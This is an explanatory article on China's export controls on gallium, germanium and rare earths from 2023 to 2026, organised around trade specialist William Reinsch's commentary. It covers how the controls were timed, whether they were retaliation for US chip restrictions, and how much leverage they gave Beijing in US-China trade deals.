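# William Reinsch on China's export controls on gallium, germanium and rare earths

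## William Reinsch and the Chinese controls he comments on

William Alan Reinsch (born 1946) is an American trade policy specialist who ran the US government's export controls from 1994 to 2001. An export control is a government rule that forbids sending certain goods or technology abroad, or requires permission to do so. Since 2017 Reinsch has commented on trade for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, in a weekly column and on the podcast The Trade Guys. China put export controls on two minor metals, gallium and germanium, in 2023, and on a group of metals called rare earths in 2025. Makers of chips, magnets and weapons need these metals, and most of the supply comes from China. China imposed the controls during a long dispute over the US chip controls, which since October 2022 have limited sales to China of advanced semiconductors and the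 tools and software to make them.

Before he ran export controls, Reinsch spent about 20 years as a congressional aide, mostly to Senator John Heinz of Pennsylvania, and worked on five revisions of the Export Administration Act, the law behind those controls. President Bill Clinton nominated him as under secretary of commerce for export administration in January 1994, and he held the post from that May until March 2001. His bureau, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security, handled the rules on which American goods needed an export licence and processed licence applications. He oversaw the first major rewrite of its regulations in more than four decades and reorganised how government departments jointly reviewed applications. He gave particular attention to controls on fast computers, microprocessors and encryption, which were about the closest 1990s equivalent to today's chip controls.

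After leaving government, Reinsch was president of the National Foreign Trade Council from 2001 to 2016. The council represents multinational companies on trade and tax, and he argued for freer trade and against sanctions that the United States imposes alone. During those years he also sat on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China, and he chaired it for part of that time. Until 2025 he also advised clients of the law firm Kelley Drye & Warren on export control rules.

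Reinsch has both administered export controls and represented exporters subject to them. This experience makes his views useful on how a licensing office works and how companies respond when one gets in their way. It may also make him quicker to see the harm a control does than what it protects. His inside knowledge is of the American system, and he is an outside observer of Beijing's motives, like most others in Washington who write about them.

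Reinsch retired from CSIS on March 29, 2026. He gave the date in a note at the end of *A Summit of Equals*, his CSIS column on that year's meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, where he also said he planned to continue the column and the podcast. He has continued both, and his official CSIS biography, *William Alan Reinsch*, lists a podcast episode from November 23, 2026 and a column from the next day. The biography also lists a report on US controls on chip-design software that he wrote with Altynay Junusova. CSIS published the report on October 6, 2025, three days before China announced its broadest rare-earth rules.

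### How an export control works

Most export controls start with a list of goods, which a government describes by their technical features. Many are dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. An exporter whose product fits a description has to ask for permission before shipping it. The exporter tells officials who the buyer is, who will end up using the goods and what for, and the officials decide whether to allow the export.

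This licensing requirement does not by itself stop exports. Officials can approve an application quickly, ask for more paperwork, or delay a decision. They can therefore slow or increase supply without changing the law, which is a large part of why governments like licensing.

An export ban can use the same licensing system, with refusal as the default. When China cut off gallium sales to the United States in December 2024, its Ministry of Commerce kept the licence requirement but announced that it would in principle refuse to grant licences. Lawyers call this a presumption of denial, and the words "in principle" leave officials some room for exceptions.

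An extraterritorial rule also binds foreign companies that trade goods outside the country that made the rule. A government's control over a shipment normally weakens once the goods reach the buyer. An extraterritorial rule applies to every resale because of the material in the goods or the technology used to make them. Chinese officials can't inspect a magnet factory in Germany, but a factory that depends on Chinese metal has reason to comply because the ministry can refuse it the next shipment.

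### What the metals do

Producers recover gallium and germanium as by-products, gallium mostly from refining aluminium ore and much of the germanium from zinc processing. Neither is a rare earth, though news reports often group them with rare earths. Gallium combined with arsenic or nitrogen makes semiconductors that handle high frequencies and high power better than silicon does, so it is used in radar and in the radio chips of phones. Germanium lets infrared light through, so it is used in lenses for night-vision and thermal sights. Makers of optical fibre also add it to the glass core.

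Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Despite the name, they are fairly common in the ground, but separating them from one another is chemically difficult and polluting. Their best-known use is in permanent magnets. A few of the heavier ones, dysprosium, terbium and samarium, matter most here because they let a magnet get hot without losing its magnetism. A briefing on US dependence on China, *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, lists electric-car motors, wind turbines, precision-guided munitions and fighter-jet actuators among the uses, and finds no commercial substitute for most of them.

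Rare earths are linked to chips less directly, mostly through the machines that make them. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains that magnets with dysprosium keep working in the heat of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and of ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into it. Yttrium compounds line the chambers where a corrosive plasma etches the circuits, which makes the chambers last longer. Chipmakers also use rare earths in sputtering targets, slabs of material that they bombard to lay down very thin films. If a chip factory were cut off from these metals, its first problems would probably be with equipment and spare parts.

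### The Chinese measures from 2023 to 2025

China's Ministry of Commerce issues its controls as numbered notices, which some translators call announcements. Each of these came after a US measure on trade or technology:

- July 3, 2023, in force from August 1: exporters need a licence to send gallium, germanium and a number of their compounds to any country.
- December 3, 2024: the ministry will in principle approve no licences for gallium, germanium, antimony (another minor metal) or superhard materials bound for the United States, and will look harder at who is buying graphite there. A separate clause forbids sending any dual-use item to US military users or for US military purposes.
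- April 4, 2025: exporters need a licence for seven rare earths (samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium) and for alloys, compounds and magnets made with them.
- October 9, 2025: a package of notices adds five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), rare-earth equipment and know-how, battery materials and synthetic diamond. One of the notices extends licensing to goods that foreign companies make and sell abroad.

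The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) set out the extraterritorial part of the October package in *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). Under the notice, a company outside China needs a Chinese licence to ship a listed item to a third country if Chinese rare earths make up 0.1 percent or more of the item's value. A $2,000 motor assembly would reach that threshold with $2 worth of Chinese dysprosium. The company also needs a licence if it made the item with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling, or if it is reselling a listed item that came from China.

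Which finished goods the 0.1 percent rule would have covered is less clear than much of the commentary suggested. In *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security institute in Washington, described the October controls as aimed at all products with components above the threshold. The list attached to Notice No. 61 is narrower. It includes certain magnets, the parts and modules that contain those magnets, and sputtering targets, but does not include cars or phones. However, the ministry also drafted a form for sellers to give their customers, and the form applies the threshold to any item that works on its own. An exporter who read both could reasonably have been unsure whether the rule covered a finished product.

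The notice also sets different rules for different buyers and uses. In principle the ministry refuses foreign military users, companies on its control and watch lists, and subsidiaries that such companies own to 50 percent or more. It also refuses anything that might improve a military's capabilities. It reviews applications case by case when the goods are for advanced chips (logic chips of the 14-nanometre generation or smaller and memory chips with 256 or more layers), the equipment and materials for making them, or research and development of AI with potential military uses. The notice doesn't define "potential military uses" or set a test for approval. Since a great deal of AI research has some conceivable military use, officials would have had wide discretion over which laboratories and suppliers to restrict. Exporters don't need a licence for goods for medical emergencies and disaster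 relief, but they must email the ministry within ten working days of the export.

The law firm Pillsbury called Notice No. 61 China's first attempt at an extraterritorial rule under its export control law. Geopolitechs disputes that the practice was new, citing South Korean press reports that after April 2025 Chinese officials wrote to Korean manufacturers telling them to stop selling equipment with Chinese heavy rare earths to the US military or its contractors. If those reports are right, the October notice formalized what officials had already been demanding by letter.

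### What is in force in December 2026

Most of the October package has never taken effect. The controls on the five additional rare earths, equipment, batteries and diamond were due to start on November 8, 2025, and the 0.1 percent rule on December 1. On November 7, after Trump and Xi had agreed a truce in South Korea, the ministry suspended the whole package until November 10, 2026 (Chen and Woo, 2025, *China announces one year suspension of expanded rare earth export controls*, Reuters). By then only the controls on rare-earth know-how and on the resale of Chinese-made items had taken effect, about four weeks earlier. Two days later the ministry also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States until November 27, 2026.

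Both suspensions were therefore due to lapse last month, but the ministry extended each by only two months. On November 9 it extended the suspension of the October rules to January 10, 2027. It gave no further details while the two governments negotiated a longer-lasting trade deal, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On November 24 the ministry extended the suspension of the gallium and germanium ban to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). China has repealed none of these rules. If the ministry doesn't extend the suspensions again, the rules will return without new legislation, and the 0.1 percent rule would presumably apply for the first time.

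The truce left other controls in place, including the 2023 licensing requirement for gallium and germanium. The ban on dual-use exports to US military users also stands, as the state-run Global Times noted in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The April 2025 licensing requirement for seven rare earths remains too, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) in Global Rift, a small newsletter. Its account is consistent with the official suspensions, which do not include the April requirement.

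This December, a Chinese trader needs a licence to export gallium to an American maker of phone chips, and the ministry may well grant it. The trader cannot export gallium to an American missile contractor. Exporting dysprosium magnets to a German carmaker requires a licence under the April 2025 rule, but exporting holmium to the same carmaker does not, at least until January 10.

General licences, standing approvals that cover many shipments, could have made this easier. In November 2025 the White House announced that, under the truce, China would issue them for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite going to American users and their suppliers. Pillsbury found no mention of general licences in the Chinese ministry's own announcements after the summit.

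China has also added controls aimed at named companies rather than materials. On June 22, 2026, the ministry put ten American firms on its export control list in response to a longer US list of alleged Chinese military companies. Most are defence firms, but the list also includes MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build up rare-earth production in the United States. According to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026), Chinese exporters may no longer sell dual-use items to the ten firms, and no one in any country may pass Chinese-made ones on to them. These restrictions, which are also extraterritorial, took effect immediately, during the truce. A company with a special need can apply to the ministry for approval. *China Hits Back*, an analysis by the data firm Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), describes the listing as largely symbolic for China's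 magnet exports but predicts higher costs and delays for American rare-earth projects.

Since July 1, 2026, anyone has been able to report suspected violations of the controls on strategic minerals to the ministry, including shipments routed through a third country to evade the rules. According to Global Times' *China improves reporting system for strategic mineral export control violations* (2026), informants who give their names may get a reward if the tip is verified, and exporters who report themselves can expect a lighter penalty.

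On July 24 the ministry barred dual-use exports to 14 entities in the European Union, on much the same terms as for the American firms. The EU had put 14 mainland Chinese and Hong Kong companies under its Russia sanctions the day before. The ministry's list includes the German arms maker Rheinmetall; Vigo Photonics, a Polish maker of infrared detectors; and InPACT, a French supplier of wafers for some specialised chips. According to SMM's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026), China had already restricted seven other European entities in April.

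## Are the controls retaliation for US chip restrictions?

China's July 2026 measures against European companies came a day after EU sanctions on Chinese ones, and several of its mineral controls have followed a foreign measure about as closely. That is why commentators so often call the controls retaliation: China imposed them because of something the other side had done, and wanted the other side to know it. Where the US chip controls are supposed to be the cause, the claim depends on four premises:

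1. The United States or an ally restricted chip technology first.
2. China acted soon afterwards.
3. China restricted something related, such as a metal that chipmakers need.
4. Beijing meant this as an answer.

Dates and lists of goods settle most of the first three. The fourth concerns intention, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect.

### What Reinsch has said

Reinsch made his clearest statement on this in an October 2025 CSIS column, *What Goes Around Comes Around and Other Cliches*. He found it odd that China's new rare-earth rules had surprised the Trump administration, "because China always retaliates". He said the US had provoked the rules by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment a few weeks earlier and by announcing port fees on Chinese ships, which it began charging on October 14. China answered with rare earths, he argued, because that is where it has leverage.

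He also thought both governments were playing a "leverage game" before the summit. Trump had threatened an extra 100 percent tariff from November 1, just after the planned meeting, and Reinsch took the date as a sign of bargaining. He suggested that a misunderstanding might explain the American surprise. Beijing may have understood the latest ceasefire as a promise of no new measures at all, while Washington thought it had only exchanged some export controls for magnets. If so, Chinese officials could sincerely have seen the new US controls as a breach.

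All this was a side point in a column about hypocrisy, and Reinsch gave no evidence for "always". Taken literally, the word is too strong. In April 2025 China matched US tariffs up to 125 percent and then announced that it would not respond to further increases, according to *China's mineral export restrictions*, Wachtmeister's 2025 study for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs. "Always" also sets no time limit on a response, so almost any Chinese measure could count as one.

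No comparable statement in Reinsch's own words is available on why China imposed the 2023 licensing requirement, the December 2024 ban or the April 2025 rare-earth controls. His podcast did cover Chinese mineral controls in each period. The Trade Guys' *Chips Wars*, the episode of July 6, 2023, is subtitled "China Strikes Back". Brown, Miller and Reinsch's *China's Shots Across the Bow, Nippon Steel Woes, and the H1-B Debate* returned to the subject around January 2025. The description of an April 2025 episode, Miller and Reinsch's *Letters from the Trade War*, calls the controls "retaliatory". But titles and descriptions are publicity copy and don't establish what he argued.

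### The measures in pairs

Wachtmeister compiled a side-by-side chronology of US and Chinese measures from 2022 to 2025. Most of the pairs below come from it, but it omits the September 2025 US rule and ends before the 2026 listing.

| Earlier measure | Chinese measure | Gap | About chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, October 7, 2022; Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking tools, March 2023 | Gallium and germanium licensing, July 3, 2023 | Nine months; over three months | Yes |
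| Tighter US chip controls, October 17, 2023 | Graphite licensing, October 20, 2023 | Three days | Yes |
| None listed nearby | Ban on exporting magnet-making technology, December 21, 2023 | – | – |
| None listed nearby | Antimony licensing, August 15, 2024 | – | – |
| New US chip rules, December 2, 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US, December 3, 2024 | One day | Yes |
| US tariff of 10 percent, February 4, 2025 | Licensing for tungsten and four other metals, February 4, 2025 | Same day | No |
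| "Reciprocal" US tariffs, April 2, 2025 | Licensing for seven rare earths, April 4, 2025 | Two days | No |
| US affiliates rule, September 29, 2025 | Rare-earth package, October 9, 2025 | Ten days | Partly |
| Longer US list of alleged Chinese military companies, June 8, 2026 | Controls on ten US firms, June 22, 2026 | Two weeks | No |

The 2023 licensing requirement is the hardest to classify. It came nine months after the first chip controls, which is a long time for a reply, although TIME reported in 2023 that Chinese diplomats had been threatening retaliation ever since. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, noted that some observers linked the requirement to new Dutch export restrictions. Fastmarkets' *Are China's export curbs on gallium and germanium a political symbol* reports that China announced it one day after fresh curbs on chipmaking equipment and just before US Treasury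 Secretary Janet Yellen visited China.

Beijing denied that the controls targeted any country. Its officials called them "non-discriminatory", according to ICAS (2023), a Washington institute on US-China relations, and S&P Global reported a ministry spokesperson as saying that exporters who followed the rules would get permits. Wachtmeister's customs figures cast doubt on this. Chinese shipments of gallium and germanium to the United States and the Netherlands stopped when the controls took effect on August 1, 2023, and had not resumed by October 2025. This looks like punishment, since the Netherlands had just restricted exports of chipmaking machines, but Japan had restricted them too and was receiving Chinese gallium again after a pause of some months.

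A former Chinese vice minister of commerce was blunter than the ministry, telling China Daily that the controls were only the beginning of China's countermeasures, according to the legal blog network LexBlog. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths*, by Reinsch's colleagues, later called the 2023 step largely a "warning shot", and Wachtmeister likewise thinks the main aim was probably to deter further US technology controls.

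The December 2024 ban looks much more like retaliation. The United States issued new chip rules on December 2, and the next day China banned US-bound exports of metals that chipmakers use. The ban took effect immediately, while the earlier controls came with weeks of notice. FDD's *China Retaliates Against U.S. Semiconductor Restrictions by Banning Critical Mineral Exports* (2024) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry denouncing the US rules as "malicious suppression of China's technological progress". In the commentary *U.S. Export Controls Come Home to Roost* (2024), Zhou, a former Chinese diplomat, described China's response as unusually swift and partly vengeful.

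Another reason to think Beijing wanted Washington to notice is that the ban stopped little direct trade. By Wachtmeister's figures, the United States was already getting no gallium or germanium directly from China under the licensing system. The ban added a prohibition on sending the metals through third countries and a public announcement that named the United States.

China imposed the rare-earth controls of April 2025 in retaliation for tariffs, not chip restrictions. They came two days after Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs, in the same Chinese response as a 34 percent tariff on all American goods. Gracelin Baskaran, who directs critical minerals research at CSIS, said at a briefing that month, *Analyzing the Escalating U.S.-China Trade Conflict and Rare Earth Export Restrictions* (2025), that China had imposed the December ban in response to President Biden's chip rules and the new controls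 in response to the tariffs. Hendrix (2025), in *China, Mineral Coercion, and US National Security Risks*, also traced China's mineral controls to the technology dispute and their expansion to the tariffs. The United States did ban exports of chip-design software to China that spring, but not until May 29, after China had imposed the April controls.

China presented its October 2025 package as partly a response to a new US rule. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. On September 29 its affiliates rule extended the restrictions to any company that listed ones own by 50 percent or more. The rule affected Chinese chip companies, but it covered listed companies in every industry. China's commerce ministry announced its own package ten days later. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare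 Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), a ministry spokesman presented the package as a response both to the US rule and to the risk of diversion, meaning that goods reach buyers whom the exporting country wants to exclude. This is the most direct official evidence that China meant any of the main mineral controls as a response to US restrictions.

Reinsch doesn't name the affiliates rule, though it is probably at least part of what he meant by stricter controls "a few weeks earlier". He observes that China copied American methods. *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Jones Day, identifies three that China copied: the 50 percent ownership rule, the threshold for Chinese content (called a *de minimis* rule in the US) and the rule on goods made with Chinese technology (a foreign direct product rule).

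Reinsch compared China's threshold for rare-earth content to the American foreign direct product rule. The threshold more closely resembles the American *de minimis* rule, but China copied both rules, so his larger point is still correct.

### Other explanations

Beijing's explanation for nearly all of these measures is national security. The ministry gave this reason for gallium and germanium in 2023 and for graphite that October, and from 2024 it added international obligations such as non-proliferation. Internet Governance Project's *What Will China's New Export Controls Achieve?* (2023) called the security explanation a "nominal pretext" borrowed from the United States. That seems a little too dismissive, because the metals do have military uses, and a government that expects a hostile relationship has reason to keep them from the other side's military. But security alone doesn't explain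 the timing, since gallium had been useful in radar for many years before July 2023.

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer took a harsher view of the October package, calling it "a global supply chain power grab" in a remark quoted in Reinsch's column. If Greer is right, the affiliates rule was at most a pretext for something Beijing wanted anyway. The breadth of the package favours this view, since it reached well beyond rare earths and bound companies in countries that had no part in the US rule. It would also have been a lot to draft in ten days. China already had the legal power, since the extraterritorial notice implemented Article 49 of its existing regulations on dual-use exports, according to Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths*. And if the South Korean press reports are right, Chinese officials had been making similar demands by letter since the spring.

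Under the truce, Washington suspended the affiliates rule and Beijing suspended the October package for the same year, as Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) reported. This exchange does not establish that the US rule prompted the Chinese package, because even if China had planned the package for other reasons, it could still have traded it for relief from the rule.

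The Trump–Xi summit is an alternative explanation for the October date. CSIS's *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025), published on the day of the announcement, noted that the controls came ahead of the meeting and said that they strengthened Beijing's negotiating position. Most of the new controls were to start only after the two presidents had met. Reinsch inferred bargaining from the date of Trump's threatened tariff, and the same inference can be drawn from the date of China's controls.

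A third reading is that China has been building a permanent export control system on the American model, and would have done so regardless of any particular US action. Its Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, two and a half years before the gallium and germanium controls. MERICS described a "long game" in which Beijing gradually refines a tool for controlling technology supply chains. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis describes the start of a control regime parallel to the American one, but also classifies the December 2024 ban as retaliation.

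Wachtmeister suggests that, apart from any quarrel over chips, Beijing might want such a system to preserve its dominance of mineral supply, keep more of the manufacturing at home, and slow Western rearmament. The gallium trade gives some support to the manufacturing motive. China's monthly exports of unwrought gallium fell by 66 percent on average after the controls, but exports of more processed, wrought gallium fell by only 4 percent. Beijing would have little reason to spare the processed metal if it simply wanted to punish foreign chipmakers, but it would have one if it wanted the processing done in China.

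### What timing can and cannot settle

In *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*, CSIS researchers Luck and Gray found "strong evidence" that China's export control system had developed largely in direct response to American measures, especially Entity List additions, the foreign direct product rule and limits on chip sales. They based this on the sequence of events in four case studies, covering August 2020 to February 2025, drawn from an International Institute for Strategic Studies record of US and Chinese export controls. China often responded within days. But Luck and Gray also wrote that China's actions were "not simply short-term responses" and were part of a longer shift by both countries towards using export restrictions as a weapon.

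Four chosen cases can illustrate a pattern but can't establish how often it holds. That would also require counting the US measures that drew no Chinese response and the Chinese measures that didn't closely follow a US one. Wachtmeister's chronology, which he warns isn't comprehensive, includes two such Chinese measures, the magnet-technology ban of December 2023 and the antimony controls of August 2024. He studied the timing and design of the controls, along with customs data, and concluded that those of 2023 and 2024 were primarily a response to US technology restrictions, while those of 2025 belonged to the wider trade war.

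US measures have also become so frequent that some Chinese measures would closely follow one by chance. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, the United States added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018, and 264 in 2024. It adds companies in batches, so there were far fewer announcements than companies, though still many. As an illustration, if Washington took one notable measure a month on random dates, an unrelated Chinese measure would have about a 28 percent chance of coming within ten days after one, and about a 3 percent chance of coming within a day. The ten-day gap before the October 2025 package is therefore weak evidence of retaliation by itself, while the one-day gap in December 2024 is much stronger evidence.

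A one-day gap between a US rule and a Chinese control makes coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't establish retaliation. A ministry might act that quickly because it is angry about the rule, or because it has already prepared a measure and is waiting for a good occasion to use it. The faster the response, the more of it officials must have prepared beforehand. China's commerce ministry had published a unified list of dual-use goods shortly before the December 2024 ban, and CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* noted that the list made the ban easier to carry out.

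Governments plan their responses in advance, so preparation doesn't make a measure less retaliatory. SMM, for example, calls the June 2026 listing both retaliation and a "long-planned institutional response". The disagreement is over what China would have done if the United States had held back. *Elemental Leverage*, a 2026 essay by Richards and Hanacek for the Center for International Maritime Security, says that China's chief trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, warned in August 2025 that China would restrict metals if Washington kept tightening its technology controls. If that account is accurate, Beijing carried out a conditional threat with the October package, which somewhat weakens Greer's reading.

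US actions influenced the timing of China's controls more than the choice of minerals. In February 2024 the consultancy Trivium tried to predict which minerals China would control next by considering how much China's rivals needed each one, how far China dominated the supply, and whether a control would hurt Chinese industry. According to Wachtmeister, Trivium ranked tungsten first and rare earths third among the minerals at risk. China imposed controls on both within 14 months, each time when new US tariffs arrived.

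The April 2025 licensing requirement is still in force after 20 months, which also suggests that it was not only an answer to the tariffs. If it had been, China should have lifted it once Washington backed down and the two governments sharply cut their tariffs that May. Instead, they agreed in June to speed up rare-earth licences.

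## How much leverage the controls give Beijing

When China agreed in June 2025 to speed up rare-earth licences, Washington had to give something in return. This is the usual reason for saying that the controls give Beijing leverage, meaning the ability to change what another government does by threatening or imposing harm it can't easily avoid. China's market share, from which commentators often infer leverage, isn't enough to establish it. A seller with 98 percent of a market may have little hold over customers who have full warehouses, can use another material, or can open a rival plant by next year. The seller also has to be able to afford the lost sales.

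### Gallium compared with magnets

Gallium should give China the most leverage, judging by market share alone. China produced 98 percent of the world's low-purity gallium in 2024 but only 68 percent of its germanium, according to CSIS. For rare earths, China's share of refining is up to 91 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in S&P Global's *Rare earth trade détente could undermine Western investments* (2026). GMF's *Rare Earth Statecraft Phase Two* puts its share of magnets at 90 percent. China's hold on heavy rare earths was even stronger. No company outside China produced commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide until the Australian firm Lynas did so in Malaysia in May 2025, according to *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, a 2026 CSIS paper by Baskaran and Meredith Schwartz.

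The gallium market is tiny, though. The world uses less than 700 tonnes a year. In May 2025 gallium cost $687 per kilogram in Rotterdam, more than 150 percent above its price before the controls. At that price, the world's annual supply would cost under $500 million. Official figures put American factories' use at about 20 tonnes, which would cost roughly $14 million and fit in one shipping container. CSIS estimates that American use is up to 200 tonnes when the gallium in imported wafers, magnets and LEDs is included. Buyers can stockpile these amounts, and most can afford a much higher price.

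A full Chinese embargo on gallium would be worse. CSIS cites a US Geological Survey estimate that it could cost the American economy $8 billion, with the largest losses in semiconductors. That is many times what the metal is worth, but only about 0.03 percent of US GDP. The loss would be serious for chipmakers, but hardly enough by itself to make a government rewrite its chip policy.

American buyers also got around the controls by buying from Japan, Germany and elsewhere after direct imports from China stopped in 2023. Much of that metal starts out in China. Japanese refiners, for example, use about 60 percent Chinese primary gallium and 40 percent recovered scrap. A refiner that resells to Americans risks losing its own supply, so CSIS expected these sales to shrink. New plants face another obstacle because one Chinese company, Sunresin, makes up to 90 percent of the resin that extracts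 gallium most cheaply. China put the extraction technology under control in January 2025, and industry sources told CSIS that exports of the resin had stopped.

The magnet shortage did damage much faster. Chinese magnet exports fell 73.4 percent year on year in May 2025, to 1,239 tonnes. By early June carmakers were warning that their stocks of certain parts containing rare earths would last only days, according to Chou, of the Hudson Institute. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* reports that American manufacturers had begun shutting down operations. Magnets make up a small part of a car's price, but the car can't leave the factory without the motors that contain them. CSIS found no comparable stoppages from the gallium controls in 2025, only a warning that companies might soon face them.

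Selling less costs China very little, at least in the short run. Its exports of rare-earth ore and metals earned $308.3 million in the first half of 2026, according to the Indian news agency ANI's *China Rare Earth Export Value Jumps 61.1% in H1 2026* (2026), while its total exports exceed $3 trillion a year. Volume fell by 6.4 percent and value rose by 61.1 percent, so average revenue per tonne rose by about 72 percent, though a change in the mix of metals may explain part of that. Chinese magnet makers are in a worse position, because a control on magnets takes away their foreign customers. *China's Weaponization of Gallium and Germanium* (2023), by John Seaman of the French institute Ifri, argued that broad use of the gallium and germanium controls could hurt China's own industry even more than its targets. Gallium became cheaper inside China, partly because the country's solar industry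 was using less of it, and producers there had metal they could have sold abroad for far more.

### Exports and prices after the first shock

Total magnet exports recovered to 5,238 tonnes in March 2026, above the roughly 4,660 tonnes that the 73.4 percent fall implies for May 2024. Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, describes record sales in the first half of the year, with magnets flowing freely to most countries but not to the United States or, since January, Japan.

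American buyers have done worse than European ones. In November 2025, just after the truce, Chinese magnet shipments to Europe rose 60 percent from a year earlier, while American imports fell 11 percent. In August 2026, shipments to the United States were 512 tonnes, 20 percent less than in July, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). One month's figure is weak evidence of political pressure, even though Xi visited Washington a month later. China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026) reports that Japan's magnet imports from China fell 52.2 percent year on year in July and 17.1 percent in August.

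Yttrium is a clearer case. Baskaran and Schwartz report that China sent the United States 333 tonnes in the eight months before the April 2025 controls and 17 tonnes in the eight months after, a fall of about 95 percent. Weak demand can't explain the fall, because aerospace manufacturers were rationing yttrium, which they use in coatings that keep engine parts from melting.

Prices also suggest that licences are still holding back supply. In April 2026 dysprosium oxide delivered to North America cost $2,000 per kilogram, ten times its price in China, and terbium oxide cost more than five times its Chinese price. Traders would normally close most of such a gap by buying in China and selling in North America, so it can persist only if something stops them.

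### What each government gave

Reinsch set out the terms of the Geneva deal in his May 2025 CSIS column, *United States and China*, and those of the London deal a month later in CSIS's *Leverage*. Kyle Chan and other Brookings Institution scholars assessed the Busan truce. S&P Global's *US says China agreed to address rare earth supply concerns* (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the Beijing summit.

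| Deal | Washington gave | Beijing gave |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2025 | Cut new tariffs from 145 to 30 percent | Cut tariffs from 125 to 10 percent; took 28 US firms off its export control list; promised to pause the new rare-earth controls |
| London, June 2025 | Lifted curbs on chip-design software and, apparently, aircraft parts; agreed to keep admitting Chinese students | Agreed to resume magnet exports and license more rare earths |
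| Busan, October 2025 | Suspended the affiliates rule and port fees for a year; lowered tariffs | Suspended the October rare-earth package for a year; promised soybean purchases and help against fentanyl |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Announced no new concession on technology | By the White House's account only, promised to address shortages of yttrium and other minerals |

Rare earths aside, both governments had an obvious reason to cut tariffs at Geneva, because rates above 100 percent were choking trade in both directions. Each cut its rate by 115 percentage points, and China's promise to pause its rare-earth controls was one part of the deal. Chinese officials then delayed the licences, and Washington imposed the software curbs at the end of May.

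Rare earths did win the American concession in London, but Washington had only recently created the curbs it gave up. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says that the United States had sought leverage to make China issue mineral licences. It calls the software curbs that Washington traded away "transactional", unlike the "foundational" controls on chipmaking equipment, which Washington kept and which are meant to hold back Chinese chip production. CSIS's *London Calling* likewise noted that the main semiconductor restrictions did not appear to be open to negotiation. Mira Rapp-Hooper, one of the Brookings scholars, writes that the administration also promised China in June an indefinite pause on new technology controls. If so, that promise was more valuable to Beijing than the removal of the software curbs.

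At Busan, rare earths clearly influenced an American export control, the affiliates rule. Policy Magazine's *Letter from Washington* reports that both governments confirmed the paired suspensions. Chan says the rule would have brought thousands more companies under US controls. His Brookings colleague Jonathan Czin objects that the deal set a precedent of trading away previously non-negotiable export controls. Chris McGuire, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, told SupplyChainBrain, a logistics publication, that American controls are narrow and need frequent updating as technology changes, so a freeze on new ones favours China. However, both governments mainly gave up measures they had only just announced, since the affiliates rule was a month old and most of China's package had not started.

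It is harder to tell whether the controls led Washington to reopen AI chip sales. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, which the company had designed to stay within US limits, but it reversed itself in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the reversal was a concession for magnets, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate after the London talks that the US would not trade chips for rare earths. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump four days before the company announced the change, and officials had adopted his argument that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The government also took 15 percent of the revenue.

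In August 2025, Reinsch discussed the H20 in CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* without mentioning rare earths. Setting out the critics' case, he wrote that the administration had hinted at other reasons, namely the payments and Trump's wish to meet Xi. Rare earths probably contributed to the H20 decision, since Lutnick had reason to know, but there were enough other reasons that Trump might have made it anyway.

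In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200, this time for 25 percent of the revenue, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. CSIS's *Export Controls* says officials approve these exports case by case. The link to minerals is weaker here because China had already suspended its October package, but its April licensing requirement still gave Washington a reason to keep Beijing content.

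Washington's gains in Beijing in May 2026 are uncertain. The White House said China would address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, as well as restrictions on rare-earth processing equipment. China's Ministry of Commerce did not mention rare earths in its own summary. Henry Sanderson, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, told S&P Global that the American wording implied China would keep its licensing system. He also found it odd that the White House included neodymium, since the April 2025 controls did not cover it.

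### How Reinsch's view changed

After the Geneva talks, Reinsch thought the United States had come out slightly ahead, but he called the result "more of a ceasefire than a victory for either side". He expected the next round to end in another small deal. China would not restructure its economy, and Washington would not weaken its technology controls to suit China. He wrote that it would then be fair to say China had won, because it would have given up very little.

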